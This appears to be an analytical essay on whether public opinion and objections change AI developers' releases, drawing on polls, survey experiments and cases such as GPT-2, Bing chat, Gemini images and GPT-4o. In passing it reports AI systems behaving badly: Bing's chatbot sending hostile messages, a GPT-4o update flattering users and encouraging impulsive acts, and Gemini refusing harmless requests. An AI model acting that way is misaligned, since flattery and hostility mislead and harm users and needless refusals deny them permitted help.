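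Support for stopping AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The same opinions could produce both this result and the seemingly contradictory CBS result, because a pause "until" something happens sounds temporary, and few people want a product that nobody has shown to be safe. The group also has an interest in the answer, so its wording deserves more suspicion than a newspaper's.

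Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries the Pew Research Center surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 82.6% of respondents expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, 40.9% expected mass unemployment, and 28.4% expected AGI. Many thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away, and people who believe that have little reason to press developers about an AI takeoff now. Frontier developers sell to customers worldwide, so American polls may overstate disapproval among their users as a whole.

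### Five years of repeated questions

Pollsters have to repeat a question as AI systems change to find out whether opinion responds to what the systems do. The Pew Research Center has the longest run of such polls. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults questioned between 22 and 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

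The table combines this series with age breakdowns from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and figures for ChatGPT use from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | not yet released |
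| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Pew asked its question from 12 to 18 December, concern was one point higher than the year before, so the launch had no visible effect at first. By the first week of August 2023, concern had risen another fourteen points. In those eight months, ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4, the Bing chatbot sent users threatening messages, and prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI. Because Pew asked the question only once a year, its polls can't separate the effects of these events. But only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so most Americans must have been judging it by what they had read or heard.

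Between 2023 and 2026, AI models improved enormously and the share of adults who had used ChatGPT more than doubled, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%. This counts against the second premise of the hopeful argument, that people treat each system as evidence of what later ones could do. If they did, concern should have risen as the systems improved. However, the question doesn't measure how concerned people are, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

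Although the total stayed flat from 2023 to 2026, concern rose by thirteen points among adults under 30 and fell by twelve among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups could see the same products and read about the same incidents, so visibility alone can't explain the difference. Expectations about work may explain some of it. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it rose from 69% to 72%.

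Other poll series show a different trend from Pew's over the past year. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Among adults under 30, Gallup's figures were 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac University found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up eleven points since April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

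Differences in wording probably account for part of the disagreement between the polls. Pew asks how people feel and offers the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in 2026. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to judge AI's effects. People can decide that a technology is harmful without feeling differently about it day to day. Anyone who claims that a particular model release turned the public against AI would first have to explain why one poll series shifted and another didn't.

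Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), from the same survey project, reports that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021 and showed more moral concern for AI systems themselves. These changes suggest that people had started to take AI more seriously.

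In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll that May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The direction of change within 2026 is unclear because the pollsters treated undecided people differently. Among all respondents, the share saying "too fast" appears to have risen from half to about two-thirds in three years and then stayed there. Among those who gave a view, it was 60% in 2023, 75% in February 2026 and 65% in September.

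This makes it hard to measure the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, the most public AI failure of the year. Pew had finished its summer survey before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, and the August round of the Reuters/Ipsos poll came afterwards. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is 63% in February and 64% in September, but those figures come from two organisations that worded their questions differently. An enormous shift would probably still have shown up, but a rise of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

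For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults twice, between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. In the full samples, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Sampling error could account for both changes. Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. The correlation between a person's two answers on AI's effect was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match, so quite a lot of people changed their minds, but their changes largely cancelled out. Many Americans may not have a settled view of AI that a new system could confirm or change.

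### Who is following whom

The Reuters/Ipsos poll came shortly after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about it. The 55% who favoured a slowdown may therefore reflect the chief executives' influence on the public rather than public pressure on their companies.

The unease predates the executives' calls in September, so the calls can't have caused it. Majorities had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025, and Pew in February 2026, that they wanted a pause or thought AI was advancing too quickly. The calls may still have made people more likely to name a slowdown as the remedy. Some of the executives had also been warning about AI for years, and those warnings may have contributed to the earlier unease.

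Comparing people who had followed the news with those who hadn't would help a little. If, for example, only 40% of those who hadn't followed it favoured a slowdown, about 62% of those who had would need to favour one for the overall figure to be 55%. But people who follow AI news differ from those who don't in age, education and many other ways, so even a gap that wide wouldn't prove that the news had persuaded anyone.

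President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to say it is moving too fast, as one would expect if people take their cue from politicians they trust. Any such influence has limits, though, since 58% of Republicans in the summer round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 9% said it had done too much.

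Public worry about AI may have begun with the developers' own warnings. That possibility weakens the claim that public worry caused the calls for a slowdown, but it has less bearing on whether the public could make the companies keep their word. Once an executive has said publicly that AI is dangerous, staff, customers and reporters can hold the company to that statement, and it becomes more embarrassing to carry on as before.

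### How much AI weighs with voters

Most of these polls asked people directly about AI. Gallup uses a stricter test of salience, asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation. AI was not among the top four answers, although 63% told Pew that same month that it was advancing too quickly.

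Surveys that ask about AI directly give a very different impression. Chapman University asked 1,221 adults about many fears in April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that harm to politics from AI came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and harm to the economy from AI came seventh, with 49.7%. Corrupt officials came first, with 61.1%. Chapman had not asked about AI in this way before, so its appearance in the top ten doesn't show that fear of AI has risen. The two surveys are compatible, since AI frightens about half of Americans when they are asked about it, but few think of it first.

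Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC News exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56%, but describes the question as covering "AI and data centers".

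People can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, because it uses power, makes noise and takes up land. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while opinion of AI's effect on the country hardly moved. Most people who turned against the buildings either hadn't turned against the technology or had disliked it already. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the centres as one of the only tangible representations of AI development. If so, voters saw and acted on the construction, and a company could answer a complaint about electricity bills by paying for its own power, without changing its models.

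Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. A politician could see this as an opening, since neither party is closely identified with the issue. Until one is, voters who want slower AI can't easily express that preference by voting.

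### Worried users

Customers can put pressure on companies more directly, by not using AI, but worry and use have mostly risen together. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in the summer of 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use of AI rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in its headline that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured.

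The Annenberg panel is an exception. Between its two rounds in 2026, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. School and university holidays might explain some of the decline, but people aged 30 to 49 also cut back. Disillusioned users could be starting to turn away from AI, but two rounds four months apart are weak evidence of this, especially since the same people's opinion of AI had not worsened.

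People can use a product and wish its makers would slow down without contradicting themselves. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over twenty years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Someone who cancels a subscription loses that help at once without changing the pace of AI. Millions of worried customers can each keep paying for this reason, so their worry never affects the company's revenue. In terms of the release rule, the growth in use suggests that general distrust alone has added little to a developer's expected loss. A customer who switches to a rival's chatbot gives up much less, so anger at a single company may cost that company more than anger at the industry would.

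People who use AI also tend to view it less negatively. In the summer Annenberg round, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Chapman found a similar but smaller gap. Neither survey establishes that using AI makes people less negative about it, because enthusiasts are more likely to use it. The two groups differed much less on policy, with 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. This gives developers little reason to expect that popular products will win them freedom from regulation.

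### What experiments can add

Survey experiments can test whether messages about AI change public opinion, even when public opinion may also shape the messages. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the messages.

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used a survey experiment to test whether people react to hearing that advanced AI will arrive soon. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in The Journal of Politics. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Participants read about the rapid progress of AI models, with forecasts for the arrival of "transformative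 AI" ranging from 2026 to 2060.

The early dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports no meaningful change in when they expected job losses to happen, or in their support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

The finding of no meaningful change is discouraging for anyone who hopes that forecasts of a fast takeoff will rouse the public, but its implications are limited. People who read the early forecasts didn't come to expect job losses any sooner, which suggests that they didn't believe the forecasts or didn't think they applied to them. The experiment therefore can't show what people would demand if they did believe them. It also concerned help for displaced workers, and someone who sees no need for a basic income might still want developers to slow down. Finally, the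 experiment could have missed a small change. Even with the sample split into just two groups, chance could produce a gap of about four percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and with more groups the gap could be larger.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm it already does, such as bias or false information, as critics had argued. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and didn't make them less concerned about current harms.

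That review sees the result as evidence against distraction in individual readers. It adds that governments, funders and regulators might still neglect present harms, because their time and money are limited, while worry apparently isn't. The experiment is mildly encouraging for campaigners trying to build public pressure, since warning about a takeoff doesn't seem to use up concern that would otherwise go to nearer problems. But more concern about catastrophe may not lead to more pressure, as Menon and Zhang's participants became more anxious without asking the government for anything more.

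Neither result shows how long the added worry lasted. People who have just read an alarming headline still have it in mind when they answer the next question, but in ordinary life they may read a cheerful story about AI in medicine an hour later. The best evidence that concern can last is the Pew series, in which the 2023 rise has held for three years. Months of news produced that rise, and a survey experiment cannot reproduce that exposure in a few minutes.

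Both experiments also used text on a screen, whereas the argument about visible capability is mostly about things that people use or watch. A closer test would show some participants a current AI agent completing a difficult task, such as a week of office work or a break-in to a practice network, and show others a weaker system from a few years earlier attempting the same task. The researchers would ask both groups how much they would give up for slower development, then ask again after six months. They would also need to ask who wanted to subscribe or buy shares in the company, because the same demonstration could increase both that interest and support for slower development.

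## Products and releases changed after public objections

Some public objections, unlike complaints to pollsters that AI is moving too fast, have harmed developers or threatened to, and the companies then changed a product or a release. Most of these changes were small, but they are useful evidence because their dates are public, so we can check who objected, how quickly the company responded and whether the change lasted after the objections died down.

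### GPT-2: caution before anyone outside complained

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent English. Outsiders could read samples, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and download a small version with 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

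The worry had started inside OpenAI. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes it through the account of a senior employee he calls Cameron. Colleagues who tried the model in 2018 told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to write fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He shared the results at work, which alarmed people more.

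OpenAI held GPT-2 back only partly because it feared misuse. Cameron and a colleague told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before models became really dangerous. OpenAI was also preparing for a public debate, which it intended to start itself. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the "exciting" uses of a similar technique, and Cameron expected Google to say little about the dangers. "We should try and frame this," he remembered thinking.

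Many of the objections came from AI researchers who thought OpenAI was being too cautious. They pointed out that GPT-2 was only slightly better than earlier models on standard measures and that other groups could soon copy it. Many called the announcement hype, and OpenAI had made the charge more believable by briefing journalists beforehand and raising capital as it moved away from being a non-profit. Shevlane thinks a laboratory can hardly avoid this charge, because the same powerful new ability that makes a model risky also earns scientific credit, so a warning about the risk sounds like a boast. Some researchers also feared that excited coverage would lead to disappointment and a loss of funding, so they wanted the public to hear less about rapid progress.

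In May 2019 OpenAI began to call its policy for GPT-2 a staged release, but the critics didn't get the full model any sooner. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the first version was 8% of the full size, the next about a quarter and the August version half. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

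By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one group of outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size model's 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. It also gave people little they didn't already have, since several groups had copied GPT-2 and larger language models had been available since August. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open copy, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's secrecy slowed research on detecting fake text more than it slowed copying.

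The delay to GPT-2 ended within the year, but staged release continued. OpenAI used it again for CLIP, an image-recognition model, in 2021, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it. Anthropic's early access programme for Claude Mythos Preview is a similar approach. Shevlane sees a bigger change with OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through the company's own servers. That gave OpenAI more control over misuse and a product to sell.

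OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 is good evidence that a developer may act on a reaction it foresees. It doesn't show much about whether the public can force a developer to act, because OpenAI chose to restrict the model and then created most of the attention itself.

### Two embarrassing launches

Microsoft had much less control over the attention its Bing chatbot received in February 2023. Early users posted conversations in which it grew hostile. Prakash (2023), writing just over a week after the launch, describes an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user turned out to be a journalist.

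That same day, a Friday, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave a technical reason, that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages. Most people who used Bing to search would therefore barely notice the limits, and engineers didn't have to retrain anything to impose them.

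Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per session and sixty a day after users asked for longer conversations, according to Engadget's *Microsoft is already reversing some of the limits*. By the end of March the limits were twenty and two hundred, four times the original figures, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Microsoft may have made the model more reliable in those six weeks, but some of the people who pushed for looser limits liked the same long conversations that had caused the trouble.

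In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could draw people, then withdrew it about three weeks later after critics on X posted pictures that got the race of historical figures wrong. Google admitted to "inaccuracies" early in the week and stopped the app from drawing people at all on Thursday 22 February, TIME reported.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world might want one, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan says Google was trying to avoid the mistakes of earlier image generators, so an effort to prevent one kind of complaint seems to have helped cause another. Companies run this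 risk whenever they adjust a product to please critics.

The pause lasted about six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported the feature's return on 28 August. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, it was available first to paying subscribers, in English, and did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or depictions of minors. It also used a newer image model, Imagen 3. Google gave up more than Microsoft had, but only one function of one app. The pause didn't affect Gemini 1.5 Pro, the more important model, which Google had released to developers the week before the pause began.

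### GPT-4o: withdrawn, removed, restored, removed again

In under a year, OpenAI faced three disputes over GPT-4o, which was for a time the default model in ChatGPT. Comparing them provides the best evidence in this section, because the company and the product were the same but the objections and outcomes differed.

The first dispute was over an update to ChatGPT's model that OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts. Users, AI experts and former executives complained, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

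OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to several changes in an update that combined badly. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which people tend to give to answers that agree with them. In a small trial before the launch, users liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response.

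Customers therefore helped produce the flattery through their clicks and then helped remove it by complaining. A company that tracks only ratings and usage may not notice that a product is annoying or harming people until they say so in public. OpenAI was also watching its own data that weekend and would presumably have found the problem eventually, so it is uncertain how much the public complaints added. The reversal came within three days of the full rollout, which suggests that the complaints at least sped it up.

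OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. Outsiders can't easily check that promise because they don't see blocked launches. GPT-4o kept its reputation for pleasing people, and many users were fond of it for that reason.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it learned how fond customers were of the older model. Some had used it for creative work, others for company or comfort. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that people cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

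Sam Altman promised on Sunday to bring back GPT-4o, and by Tuesday he had announced its return, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI restored the model for paying customers and raised their limits on GPT-5's slower "reasoning" mode. Altman said the company had underestimated how much some people valued GPT-4o's qualities. A week later, he said it had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (2025).

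This is the clearest case of customers overturning a developer's plan, and it took only a few days. It also complicates the hope that public pressure will make AI safer, because the protesters got back a model that OpenAI had partly withdrawn in April for flattering people too much. Some of them wanted it because they had grown attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites a study which found that some users of Replika, an app that offers AI companions, took its removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as their companion's death. A company that finds a product harmful after users have become devoted to it has to withdraw it over their objections.

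GPT-4o's return lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. Users were furious again. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they planned demonstrations at the company's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some tried to build their own versions of the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the "Keep4o" movement, sorts posts by theme, and its percentages imply a total of about 57,400. One person can write many posts, so this total measures the movement's activity rather than its number of supporters. Just under 10% of the posts were mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI. About 30% were about experiences with the model or trust in OpenAI.

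This time OpenAI retired the model on the announced date despite the objections, though software developers could still pay to use it in their own programs. According to TechRadar, the company said that newer versions of GPT-5 had met most of the earlier complaints and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes OpenAI's case look slightly stronger than it was, because after August only paying customers could choose the model. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying customers. That is still a small share, and some of those customers would have kept their subscriptions anyway.

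The two removals suggest that the amount of protest alone doesn't decide these disputes. In August, the anger threatened subscriptions and spoiled the launch of OpenAI's new flagship model. In February, customers had two weeks' notice and better replacements, and the company knew how few of them still used the old model. The lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT also gave OpenAI less reason to keep a model known for telling people what they wanted to hear. The August protest may still have affected how OpenAI handled the February removal, since this time the company gave a date and explained its decision in advance.

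### Grok, the erotic chatbot and Sora

The objections to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were much more serious. People used it to make fake sexual images of real people, including children, and AFP reports that this drew global condemnation in 2025. xAI then restricted Grok's image editing. The harm was obvious to anyone who saw the images, and it fell on people who had not chosen to use Grok. But this is a weaker example of social pressure than it looks, because sexual images of children are illegal in most countries and xAI faced legal danger whatever its customers thought.

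With OpenAI's erotic chatbot, the public had nothing to look at except a plan. The company said in 2025 that it would allow erotic content for adults whose age it had verified, and it shelved the feature in March 2026 before anyone outside could try it. Several groups had objected by then, and their reasons would have led to different decisions if circumstances had changed:

- Some staff doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Better engineering wouldn't have answered them.
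- Members of the company's advisory council on well-being feared that users would form emotional and sexual attachments to it, according to VICE's *OpenAI Is Pulling Back on Its Erotic Chatbot. Here's Why*. Research on attachment, which OpenAI said it wanted, could in principle have eased that fear or confirmed it.
- Investors thought the damage to the company's reputation was too great for the money it might earn. A bigger market could have changed their minds.
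- The lawsuits and the federal inquiry added legal risk, which reliable age checks would have reduced.
- Executives wanted to drop side projects and concentrate on keeping OpenAI's lead. That would have counted against a wholesome side project too.

In the same week, OpenAI announced that it was winding down Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos, which hints that this last motive mattered a good deal. People had accused Sora of filling the internet with worthless videos, a complaint that has little to do with sexual attachment or children's access to pornography. But both products were far from the company's main business, and making video takes a lot of computing power that OpenAI could use elsewhere. Closing Sora also ended a recent deal that let fans make videos of Disney characters, and the closure apparently surprised Disney. If a partner of that size had no say, online complaints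 about poor videos probably did not decide the matter.

The timing doesn't prove that both decisions had the same cause. Staff and investors may have stopped the chatbot, while cost alone may have ended Sora. Public objection explains the end of Sora less than it explains any other change described here.

### Do companies yield where yielding is cheap?

Companies might be expected to give way fastest when the harm is easy to see, the fix is cheap and the product matters little to their business. The table lists the disputes with clear timing, as a check on this expectation. It omits GPT-2, because the restriction came before the outcry, and Sora, because the outcry's role is too uncertain.

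| Dispute | First response | Cost of giving way | Importance of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile replies, 2023 | Just over a week after launch | Low: shorter conversations | High |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Within days of the criticism | Moderate: one feature for six months | Low |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Two days after the full rollout | Low: the earlier version was ready | High |
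| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Three days | Low: the old model still existed | High |
| GPT-4o's retirement, 2026 | No reversal | Keeping an old model in service | Low |
| Erotic chatbot, 2026 | Months after the plan became public | Possible future income | Low |

The visibility of a problem largely explains how quickly products changed. In the four quick cases, anyone could take a screenshot of the problem or notice that a favourite model had gone. The harm from the erotic chatbot was still a prediction, and the argument about it went on for months. But visibility wasn't enough in February 2026, when GPT-4o's users could see their loss but OpenAI no longer considered it a problem.

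How easy a change is to make also predicts how soon it comes, though this test is partly circular because quick changes nearly always arrive sooner than slow ones. Google needed six months to repair the Gemini feature, but it acted within days because it could switch the feature off. A company that sells a finished product can usually do the same or go back to an earlier version.

Some of the fastest changes were to important products, which have many customers who can leave and many reporters watching. OpenAI's two quickest reversals concerned the model that most people associated with ChatGPT, and Bing's chatbot was central to Microsoft's attempt to take search traffic from Google. The protest over GPT-4o's retirement failed partly because the model had become marginal. The concessions in the quick cases were small. Companies shortened conversations, restored the previous week's model,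 or added an option to a menu, and none gave up anything it needed to build its next system.

Six disputes are too few to establish a rule, and anyone who scores them already knows how each one ended, which could bias their scoring. If the pattern is real, it supports the prediction drawn from Baron's theory, that pressure works best on features and launches and worst on the internal work that matters most for a takeoff. OpenAI hurried in August 2025 because it expected losses from customers who missed a product, and few customers will create similar pressure over a model that doesn't exist yet.

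### The refusals nobody reports

These well-known cases also overrepresent successful objections, because a company is more likely to make news when it reverses a decision than when it discusses a complaint and carries on.

News coverage can make objections seem much more effective than they are. Suppose people make 100 serious objections in a year, companies give way to 10 of them, and reporters cover all 10 reversals but only 5 of the 90 refusals. Someone who follows the news would know of 15 disputes, 10 of which ended in a reversal. They might conclude that objections work two times in three, when the true rate is one in ten.

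OpenAI's expert testers raised doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update before its launch, but the company overruled them. Outsiders know this only because the update failed in public and OpenAI then published an explanation. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar warnings came before launches that went smoothly, or how many of those warnings were right.

Public campaigns, whether they succeed or fail, may also look more important than they are compared with private objections, because they leave more evidence. The Keep4o protest failed, but it is well documented because its members wrote tens of thousands of posts and researchers studied them. Ten employees who ask for another month of testing, or a hospital that quietly declines to renew a contract, leave much less evidence.

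A fairer test would start from the objections instead of the reversals. A researcher could list every formal complaint, open letter and organised protest aimed at a few developers in a given year, decide in advance what counts as giving way, and track each objection for twelve months. The list would miss private objections, but it would include public ones that a company ignored.

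## Comparisons across model releases, company pledges and earlier technologies

Several researchers have made counts that come close to such a test. Counting every release or promise includes the cases where nothing happened, which news of reversals leaves out. Comparing two countries or two companies gives at least a rough counterfactual. However, researchers can count only what companies or reporters have made public.

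### The same model in Europe and America

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compared European release dates with American ones in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in the UK. There were 68 instances in total, apparently counting a model twice if it was affected in both places. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of these to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unready product.

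Comparing when the same model was released in different places is a good way to measure the effect of law. The model and the developer are the same, so a gap between release dates must come from something that differs between the places. The main obstacle to release was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and authorities could not yet enforce them.

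The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but there were more delays in the EU. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If a binding law has less effect where enforcement is gentler, a promise that nobody enforces should have even less effect.

But the study can't show that law delays releases more than social pressure does. Public outcry usually spreads across borders, and a company that gives in tends to do so everywhere at once. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 from both Americans and Europeans, which would not register as a delay in the study. The causes of the delays are also uncertain, because the researchers relied on public sources. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that technology companies increasingly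 cite EU rules as the main reason for late launches. A company that wants those rules loosened has an incentive to blame them for a delay even when its product isn't ready.

The law had little effect on the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on a widely used index of capabilities. The EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European programmers could use the model in their own software from the first day. Nothing in the study suggests that a delay in Europe slowed the training of the next model in California.

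Delays in Europe became rarer, and there were none in the first five months of 2026 for models released to the public. By then developers were restricting some models by offering them only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Most of that restriction does not appear in a count of European delays.

### Promises to the White House

Voluntary promises are a better test of social pressure, because a company that breaks one damages only its reputation. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangers and protect them from theft. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 specific actions. They then looked for documents each company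 had published by the end of 2024 that showed it had taken each action. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company got credit for just over half the actions. OpenAI did best, with 25 of 30, and Apple worst, with 4.

Companies mostly got more credit for promises that outsiders can check. The eight companies whose models produce sound or pictures averaged 84% on the commitment to mark such material as AI-generated, which anyone can test. The average was only 17% for protecting a model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its company scores can't produce that figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

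The scoring method exaggerates this contrast, because a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. It is sensible for companies to keep some security details private, but a company that guards its weights well and says nothing gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected.

Visibility also doesn't explain some of the scores. Companies have to advertise rewards for outsiders who find flaws, yet their average score on that commitment was 34%. No company got credit for helping citizens understand what AI can and cannot do, although such work would be publicly visible. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Companies probably keep visible promises when doing so also helps them sell something.

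The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Reporters and campaigners watch these six most closely, so pressure could explain the gap. But the commitments were also written with companies like these in mind, and some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show which actions the companies would have taken anyway.

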